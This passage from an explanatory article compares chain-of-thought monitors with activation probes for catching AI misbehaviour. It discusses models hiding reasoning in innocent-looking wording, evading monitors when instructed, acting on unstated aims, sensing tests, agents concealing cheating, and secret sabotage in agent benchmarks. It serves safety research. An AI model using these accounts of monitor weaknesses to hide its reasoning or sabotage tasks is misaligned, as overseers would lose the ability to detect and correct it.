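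An important difference between the tasks helps explain why these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, because the model can find the suggested answer in the prompt and repeat it in a single pass. Whether it mentions the hint therefore depends only on its propensity to do so. The measure is also strict, because it requires the model to acknowledge the hint. A good monitor that had the prompt might infer the hint's influence from a strained argument, and OpenAI's intervention tests would give it credit for that. The two models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the reason for the gap still applies: nothing forces a model to write down an influence it can act on in one pass.

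### Words as memory

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may not serve the model in the way it appears to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025), a conceptual paper, proposes that reasoning tokens are best understood as a stored state of the computation. The model needs only the tokens so far to continue, since it can rebuild the cache from them. The tokens can give the next pass what it needs without being a true explanation of how the model reached its answer.

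A model that has to track whether a count is odd or even while it solves a puzzle could begin its next sentence with "So" when the count is even and "Now" when it is odd. The word would affect later passes through attention, and the answer would depend on it. A person would see ordinary prose and not know that the first word mattered. This example is invented, but training a reasoning model doesn't rule it out, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

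A paragraph of written reasoning may also look crucial to an argument when the model had already settled on its answer and would have given the same one without it. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing for this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model relied little on that reasoning to reach its answer.

This weakens the argument from necessity. Fixed depth guarantees that the information passes through the tokens, but it is readable only if the model uses words in their ordinary sense. So far, models seem to have done so. The reasoning published from the July incident is clipped and full of jargon, yet anyone who knows the subject can follow it. Korbak and colleagues warn that models could stop using words this way after more reinforcement learning, or after training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good. But in the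 two large training runs that OpenAI examined, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

### Models that need fewer words

The argument from necessity covers fewer tasks the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve about half of the math problems that would take a good school-competition entrant three and a half minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve this way had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the three-and-a-half-minute figure.

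Newer models have continued to get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports such an improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2, which means that some tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do. On those tasks, a monitor that reads the model's text now depends on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, with significantly lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The lower scores at the same length suggest that Astra's text reveals less for the amount it writes. A lower overall score could have meant only that Astra writes less, since models that write more are easier to monitor.

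OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do when asked, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, but that doesn't make the monitor any better at catching the violations that do occur.

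OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitors can still rely on written reasoning for tasks that are too hard for the model to do without it, but can rely on it less for easier tasks, where models have tended to write out their reasoning without needing to. However, the inference depends on how good the search for hidden codes is, because a code that nobody recognises would leave the same record as no code.

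Meanwhile, OpenAI has come to depend more on this kind of monitoring. After the July incident, it made chain-of-thought monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use.

### An aim the model never states

The strongest argument for reading internal states comes from cases where a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Suppose training has given a model an aim that its developers wouldn't want, such as favouring one company's products when nobody is likely to check. The model can act on this aim by slightly changing its wording here and there, without any written reasoning. In most conversations the aim makes no difference.

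Compare this model with one that lacks the aim. If both would produce a given transcript with the same probability, reading it can't help an overseer tell them apart. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of the aim after reading = odds before × P(transcript | aim) / P(transcript | no aim)

When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A more intelligent text monitor would do no better, because the text contains no evidence that distinguishes the two models. But the models have different weights, so their internal states on the same transcript can differ. This is the exception to the rule that a full transcript leaves nothing to add, because the overseer is uncertain about the weights themselves.

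In practice, a model's aim would probably leave some trace in its written reasoning, even if most runs omit it. If the aim shows in one run out of 10,000, a monitor that reads 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of coming across it. With 100,000 runs the chance is above 99.9%, provided the monitor recognises the trace. Reading many runs can therefore make up for much of what individual runs leave out, but it doesn't help with an aim that first shows when the stakes are high.

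Korbak and colleagues accept that a model can be misaligned without any visible malign reasoning, and that clean transcripts on easy tasks are weak evidence of safety. But they argue that the gravest harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, which the model would have to do in words. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general. It becomes less likely as people give models more high-stakes work, because a model with enough authority can do great damage in a single short step.

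Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, treats "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" as separate capabilities to examine. Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal states can reveal attitudes it doesn't state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readouts linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, although that figure includes cases where the model also said so.

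The argument weakens the case for text monitors more than it strengthens the case for activation monitors. An aim that training has put into the weights may not be active in every run. In a conversation about the weather, for example, an aim to favour one company's products may have no detectable effect on the activations, and reading them would then reveal no more about the aim than reading the text.

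## Why are high-dimensional internal states hard to read?

If a model acts on an aim or suspicion that it never writes down, its activations may well contain some sign of it, but the overseer has to find that sign among thousands of unlabelled numbers per token at every layer. This is hard for several unrelated reasons, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others.

### More concepts than dimensions

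Activations are hard to read partly because the individual numbers in a residual-stream vector have no special role. We can't expect the 812th number, for example, to be high whenever the model is lying. The layers read the vector through weighted sums, so someone could mix all the numbers together in a reversible way, adjust the weights to undo the mixing, and have a model that gives the same outputs from completely different numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, and it holds roughly for the residual stream too. The paper treats a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers that the model adds to the vector when the concept is present.

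A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Models seem to need many more concepts than that, and to fit them in by letting the directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose a model has to keep track of whether a text is in French, contains computer code or is sarcastic, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can use three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

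French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

The vector is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. To read one concept, you multiply the vector by that concept's direction, number by number, add up the products, and treat a negative total as zero.

| Present in the text | Vector | French reading | Code reading | Sarcasm reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
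| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number depends on more than one concept. All three concepts change the first number, while code raises the second and sarcasm lowers it. The readings are exact when one concept is present, weaker when two are, and useless when all three are. This does the model little harm if the concepts are rare. If each one appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 3 texts in 10,000 contain more than one.

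The interference is also much weaker in high dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the sketch. A vector can therefore hold far more than 4,096 concepts, as long as few are present at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more concepts than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress five made-up concepts into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important concepts when the concepts were usually present, but stored all five when they were rare, with their directions forming a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If language models do the same, an overseer who knew the directions could read off the concepts, but nobody has a list of those directions.

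### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to produce that list automatically. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector *x* from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the f's at zero. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used an autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4o that had about 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active for each token.

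Researchers hope the entries will match the model's own concepts, but training doesn't guarantee this. It is hard to check in a real model because nobody knows what the model's concepts are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked it on artificial data with known concepts. Three of the four leading designs they tested found only 7–9% of the concepts, despite reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using entries that don't match the underlying concepts.

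In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known disappointing result from using dictionaries in practice. They trained detectors to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, then tested them on prompts from other datasets, combined with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect on the new data. A detector that used the single best dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 entries could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

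The team had expected the opposite, since a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Possible explanations are that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoder missed some of the concepts that matter. A probe trained on the rebuilt vectors also did worse on the new data than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

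The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a major advance and gave fundamental research on them a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of the dictionary, because even a perfect dictionary might not have produced a detector that worked better on new data. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the team had based its decision on several failed applications and known defects as well as this experiment.

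Other results are mixed. Tillman and Mossing found that probes using each entry's highest value in the text outperformed probes on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that autoencoders occasionally did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

The DeepMind team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), its later account of the change, recommends that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset of examples instead. A developer who wants to monitor for deception already knows what to look for, but would need correctly labeled examples.

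### Labels for something nobody can observe

People can label harmful requests by reading the prompts, but a text monitor can read those prompts too. Activation monitors would add the most where the text doesn't reveal the problem, such as deception by the model, but in those cases nobody can directly observe the correct label.

Researchers therefore stage situations in which they expect a model to deceive, and label its responses as deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these labels are often doubtful. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be giving a trained response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

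A model may also be playing a role. One prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. In its answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When shown MASK prompts and asked who would most likely write them, Gemini very often named AI researchers.

The prompt sometimes seems to change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to convince it otherwise, so labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie would probably be a mistake.

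A probe trained on such cases might learn to detect role-play. It would then do well on similar cases but could still miss a model that really meant to deceive its developers.

Labels are firmer when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. But this method identifies only deception that the text already reveals, and it labels all other deception as honest. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about hiding their cheating, so they provide real examples of deception, but a text monitor could catch these too.

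The wording of staged prompts can also affect what a probe measures. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common method for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use, and treat the difference as the direction for test awareness. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, with the same tasks in every pair.

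Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. When the wordings differed, the similarity was only 0.37. By changing only the ordinary-use prompt, Noël could make the measured awareness rise with model size (a correlation of 0.94) or fall with it (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

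The correlations and the 0.8% come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters each. All of Noël's results concern one simple method, so they don't show that models lack a representation of being tested. Noël finds that adding more test questions hardly helps, while averaging over many wordings does, so developers can reduce this problem by staging the same situation in many ways. This doesn't help if all the staged situations differ from real deception in the same respect.

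### Too many ways to separate the examples

A probe has so much freedom that fitting even correct labels proves very little. In a plane, a line can split three points into any two groups, unless all three lie on one line. No set of four points can be split in every way. If they form a square, for example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves more generally that in d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in every possible way if they are in general position (roughly, if they have no special alignment), but cannot do this for any set of d + 2 points.

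You can see why by counting unknowns. For each example x, labelled +1 or −1, it is enough for the probe to satisfy

w · x + b = label

where w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. A probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 unknowns. A hundred examples give only 100 equations, which have infinitely many exact solutions. The probe can therefore separate the examples perfectly even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. This works for any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, and for half of all labellings of 8,194.

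More flexible probes have even more freedom to fit arbitrary labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an extreme example, a sine wave that can match any labels on suitably chosen points by adjusting a single number.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a flat boundary can often nearly separate labelled activations, even though real activations are not random points. Boundaries that classify the training examples identically may classify a new example differently. To choose among them, Gao and colleagues penalise large weights and use separate data to set the strength of the penalty. On a hate-speech dataset, their probes reached 74–79% accuracy on new examples at the best layer, so good separation in training was not a reliable guide to performance on new examples.

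Testing a probe on new examples from the same source can show that it memorised its training data, but not that it learned a shortcut. In an early version of the DeepMind team's training data, the harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe that detected question marks would have done well on new prompts from those two sources. The team noticed the problem because one of the best dictionary entries for separating the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the ordinary probe. A convincing test therefore needs data from a different source, with different formatting and wording.

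Another safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task, is better evidence of what the internal states encode than accuracy on the real task alone.

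*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this to rule out a shortcut. Its probes predict success or failure from a hidden state in the chain of thought, and could have scored well just by detecting how far along the chain the state was. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

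### Present but not used

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the information is present. The state contains nearly everything about the prompt, including much that has no effect on what the model does next. For example, if a model is summarising a novel about a con artist, a deception probe may be responding to the plot. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that early probing work catalogued many kinds of information in activations, but warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what its presence shows.

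To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change it and watch what happens. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The number α sets how strongly v is added, and a negative α subtracts it. If v represents that the input is probably a test, subtracting v should make the model behave more as it would outside a test. Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations completely, or copy activations from one run into another.

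*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but was unusually good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the direction was evidently connected to something the model was using.

Steering often fails, even with directions from accurate probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction related to whether the model's answer would be correct. Steering changed the outputs, but not as intended. These tests were small, though Gao and colleagues also note that a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily give a more reliable steering direction.

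The best direction for reading a concept isn't always the best one for changing it, as a two-number example shows. Suppose a model represents deception along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1). To measure deception alone, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). This probe reads deception perfectly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations raises deception by 2 and lowers formality by 1.

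The model may therefore use the information even if a steering attempt fails. Successful steering isn't conclusive evidence that it does, because a strong intervention can produce activations that the model would never compute on its own.

A monitor can work without passing this test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that a detector could rely on a side product of deception that reliably accompanies it. But further training could remove the side product without making the model less deceptive.

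### The right layer and the right token

A concept may be easy to read at only some layers. Gao and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 80% accuracy across layers on a dataset of true and false statements, but reached 89% at the best layer. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

What can be read from an internal state also depends on its position in the text. Tillman and Mossing cite earlier findings that models tend to summarise sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns, and that information about whether an answer is true is clearest at the tokens that state the answer. In the DeepMind experiments, information about harmful intent seemed to be concentrated at the marker that ends the user's turn.

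A monitor has to combine its readings from all these tokens into one score, and averaging can hide a brief signal. Suppose a probe's readings on harmless tokens vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a deceptive passage raises them by 5 on 3 tokens out of 1,000. The average rises by only 0.015, about half its standard deviation of 0.03, so it would be nearly useless for detecting the passage. Taking the highest reading works much better, because the highest of 1,000 harmless readings would usually be a little above 3. But the highest of 100,000 harmless readings would be about 4.4, so a long harmless conversation could easily look suspicious.

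Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the model's internal states over the whole passage did substantially worse than using only the state at the last token. Using the last token works when its state contains the relevant information from the passage, which is less likely for a brief lie in the middle of a long task.

When researchers try every layer and every way of pooling, the best result will look good partly by luck. Noël compared 12 implementations of the same published method, which differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other single factor in the study.

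### Does a monitor need to understand the state?

Many of these difficulties matter less if the goal is only detection. A developer who wants to catch harmful requests needs one direction that reliably separates them from harmless ones, and doesn't have to decipher thousands of other concepts. In the DeepMind experiments, the ordinary probe was the best detector, even though nobody could interpret it. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding.

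This approach works well against superposition, since a probe can find its direction from examples without a dictionary. Developers can also deal with layers, tokens and excess freedom through careful testing. The approach works less well against the label problem, because developers can call a signal reliable only after checking it against cases where they know the truth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that a detector trained on simple, staged deception might also work on strategic deception. They object that developers currently have no way to show that it does, and would need to show it before taking a costly step, such as withdrawing a model, based on the detector's output.

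Deception may also have no single internal signal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare it to a tactic in chess. A chess program may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, because its search finds that the move works. The program doesn't have to represent the concept of a discovered attack. They doubt that language models work in quite this way, but they expect simpler forms of deception to have separate mechanisms. A probe trained on one mechanism could then miss the others.

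## Do classifiers on internal states outperform monitors that read text?

A developer who wants to detect bad behaviour has to choose between building a probe and giving the transcript to another language model. In the studies that compare the two, probes tend to be better at predicting what a model is about to do. Large text monitors do as well or better when the evidence is plainly in the text.

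The results are hard to combine because the text monitors read different material in different studies. A probe that outperforms a monitor reading an agent's actions may not outperform one reading its reasoning. Most of the probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while many of the text monitors were given only an instruction.

### How to build a probe

A developer needs labeled runs of the model to build a probe. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) ran reasoning models on harmful prompts and had an automated evaluator label each answer as safe or unsafe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the conversations used to train their probes.

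The developer then runs each transcript through the model and saves the residual-stream vector of every token at one layer. Researchers can't tell from theory which layer is best, so they usually try several and keep the one that does best on examples held back from training. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

A linear probe turns a vector h into a score, and the score into a probability:

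score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

As before, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means 95%.

A run has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine their scores. Suppose a passage has four tokens, with scores of 0, 0, 4 and 0.

| Method | How it combines the tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Uses only the final score | 0 |
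| Mean | Averages all the scores | 1 |
| Maximum | Uses the highest score | 4 |
| Softmax | Averages the scores, with exponentially more weight on higher ones | 3.8 |
| Attention | Averages the scores, with weights that come from a second learned list of numbers | Between 0 and 4 |

An attention probe can learn to give informative tokens large weights even when their scores are low. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(q · h), where q is the probe's second list of learned numbers and h is the token's vector. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best and the last-token probe consistently did badly, probably because how much is at stake depends on the whole conversation.

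Next, an optimisation program adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the model's own weights alone. It minimises the average over the training runs of

log(1 + e^(−y × score))

where y is 1 for a bad run and −1 for a harmless one. A bad run with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to this total, while a bad run with a score of −3 adds 3.05, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold, for example the score that only 1% of harmless runs exceed. An error at this step can make a probe look much better than it is. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

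The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs are used to set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used chats that had nothing to do with deception. In their summary, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, they warn that the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself. Such a probe would raise false alarms on more than 1% of honest conversations about lying.

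### Predicting an answer from the reasoning

Chan and colleagues tested whether a monitor can predict from a model's reasoning if the model will comply with a harmful request. They used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all of which often complied. Every monitor received the harmful prompt and the full chain of thought, but not the answer.

In a small version of the test, a linear probe learned from 100 labelled examples, and GPT-4.1 got the same examples in its prompt. Seven computer science graduate students also made predictions, some with the examples and some without. The probe scored highest on the 60 test cases. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, and interviews suggested they had relied on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning.

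The larger tests used F1, which combines precision P (the share of answers predicted to be safe that really were safe) with recall R (the share of safe answers the monitor found):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69 to 74 out of 100 on three sets of harmful prompts, while the best text monitor on each set scored 52 to 65. One of the text monitors was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the same task, so a lack of training can't fully explain the gap. The other text monitors were weaker than they could have been, because GPT-4.1-nano is a very small model and the rest were classifiers trained to recognise harmful content rather than to predict what a model would do next.

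The probe's lead was less clear on two models trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. On a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, a harmful-text classifier roughly matched the probe on one model and scored 61 to the probe's 54 on the other.

One example shows why the task is hard for a reader. A model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway. Someone reading the objection would reasonably expect a refusal. To predict the answer correctly, they would have to know that this model often ignores its own objections. A probe trained on the model's activations could learn this.

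The probe could also predict the outcome before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. Probes trained on complete reasoning predicted the eventual answer from partial reasoning better than probes trained specifically to do so. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that whether the model will comply is often determined early.

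*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with seven models and stronger readers. Three language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the chain of thought and judged whether the answer would be harmful. The best judge for each model had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88. Probes trained on the model's own reasoning, using the maximum score over tokens, reached 0.93 to 0.97. The judges were general-purpose models without this training, so the comparison favours the probes. The labels also came from an imperfect automated classifier.

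The researchers also trained probes without examples of the model's own behaviour, using a template that showed the model a text and asked whether it was harmful. These probes worked almost as well on five of the models. On the two Gemma models, probes that took the maximum over the tokens fell to 0.86 and 0.82, but probes that averaged over the tokens did better.

Probes that read only the last token did much worse, averaging an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.925 for the maximum. Their output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the text stopped. They did better when trained on the model's own reasoning, which may be why Chan and colleagues got good results from single tokens.

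Chrabąszcz and colleagues also followed the probe's output through the whole chain of thought. At each token, the probe combines the strongest signals it has found so far into a new probability, and these probabilities form a curve. A second classifier makes a prediction from features of the curve, such as where it ends, whether it is rising and how much it fluctuates. For harmful answers, the most informative feature was where the curve settled.

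The researchers tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the plain probe had an AUROC below 0.70, using the curve raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average. Part of this gain may come from the second classifier reversing the plain probe's ranking when it is backwards. On a second set of harmful prompts, the plain probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.31, meaning that it usually gave harmful cases the lower score. When the researchers trained the second classifier on curves from these prompts, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

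An overseer who already has a text monitor would care most about cases where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. These made up 3–12% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. The probes caught roughly 40% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, and using the curve did not significantly improve this. That is much worse than the overall AUROC suggests, but a reader of the reasoning would probably miss these cases.

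### How much of the lead comes from training?

A probe has two advantages over a prompted language model, which are access to activations and training on the task. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tests that help separate the effects of the two. In each test, a monitor must infer something about a model from its reasoning or conversation. GPT-5.2 was given the text and an instruction, with either no examples or a handful. Three kinds of probe were trained on task data, with thousands of examples for one test.

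The researchers also trained a very simple text classifier, called TF-IDF, on the same data. It counts the words in the reasoning, gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and adds up the weighted counts. It doesn't use activations or any information about what the words mean.

The best of these trained methods beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tests. Across the seven main tests, only two methods, the word counter and the attention probe, scored significantly above chance on data unlike the training data. Much of the probes' lead over GPT-5.2 may therefore come from training on the task, since the word counter, a crude text-based method, gained a similar lead through training.

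The individual results on unfamiliar data varied a lot. Scores in the table with no measure named are G-mean², the measure from OpenAI's evaluations, on which random guessing gives 0.25.

| What the monitor has to work out | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Probes have an AUROC above 0.90; GPT-5.2 does worse than chance |
| Whether a frustrated model will use a command to delete itself in its next reply | Two kinds of probe do best at the chosen threshold, but GPT-5.2 has a similar AUROC |
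| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the model's stated confidence | Every method is near chance or below it |
| Whether the user's opinion swayed the answer | Probes and GPT-5.2 fall to chance; the word counter loses least |
| Whether a hint from a "Stanford professor" swayed the answer | The attention probe scores 0.67; GPT-5.2 without examples scores 0.46 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for this model | Nearly every method is close to chance |
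| Whether the reasoning is unusually long for this prompt | GPT-5.2 does best, and the attention probe about equals it |
| How undecided the model is partway through | Every method does worse than guessing the average |
| Which sentences of the reasoning could go without changing the answer | No method is particularly good |

Probes have their clearest advantage in predicting when Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning. The model often checks the same answer many times, and the text of the fifth check looks much like the text of the tenth. GPT-5.2 predicted that Qwen3-32B was about to stop in 93% to 100% of the unfamiliar cases, when it was about to stop in only 50%. The word counter did not make this error, so the text contained relevant clues that GPT-5.2 missed. Ivanova and colleagues note that a better prompt or a different model might have found them.

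In the professor test, by contrast, GPT-5.2 outperformed the best probe on familiar data, scoring 0.77 to the probe's 0.66. An earlier version of the test, in which the hint could point to a wrong answer, was too easy for text monitors. They reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered the question correctly. The researchers then made the hint always correct so that this shortcut would no longer work.

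The researchers looked for tasks on which reading the reasoning isn't enough, because they wanted to encourage better methods. The nine tests are useful for that purpose, but six wins out of nine doesn't show how often a probe would beat a text monitor on tasks chosen for other reasons.

### Judging what a conversation is about

Classifiers on internal states and monitors that read text perform much more similarly when the text itself determines the right answer. McKenzie and colleagues built monitors to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where the model's response could do serious harm. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations and tested them on six datasets not used for training, including medical notes and transcripts of AI agents using tools.

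The researchers gave all the monitors the same conversations. They fine-tuned some of the text monitors on the same synthetic data as the probes and only prompted the others. The probes did about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest AUROCs.

Llama-3.3-70B was both a text monitor and the model whose activations the probes used. The whole model, answering a question about the conversation, did better than a probe on one of its middle layers. This is expected if the judgement takes some reasoning, because the 49 layers after the probed one can do more of it.

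At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best text monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block conversations automatically. Adding just 32 examples from the test datasets to the probes' training improved them noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The prompted model received none of these examples, so the result shows how easily a probe can adapt, but not that it would beat a text monitor given the same examples.

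Probes have also done well in other comparisons on this kind of task. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that three types of probe recognised harmful prompts better than prompted language models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It describes these experiments as preliminary, and those two models are small by current standards. An earlier study, *Activation Monitoring*, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and harder for an attacker to fool.

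That study also found that probes and text classifiers made unrelated mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues similarly got better results by averaging a probe's score with a text monitor's, even when the text monitor was worse than the probe.

### Sabotage by an agent

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. In many of the transcripts, a model answers a question and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The researchers tested whether the probes could detect an agent secretly working on a harmful side task.

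To check each step of an agent's work, they added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and wrote the agent's reply for it. They read the activations once with the reply "No." and once with "Yes.", and used the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

The best probes tested on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The strongest text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much larger when false alarms had to be rare. On BashArena, at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 73% of the steps after the sabotage began, compared with 42% for Qwen monitoring itself and 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

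However, the result depends on the threshold. The next table shows the share of sabotage steps caught on SHADE-Arena by the best probe for each agent and by the better of two commercial text monitors, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Agent | Probe, 1% false positives | Text, 1% | Probe, 5% false positives | Text, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
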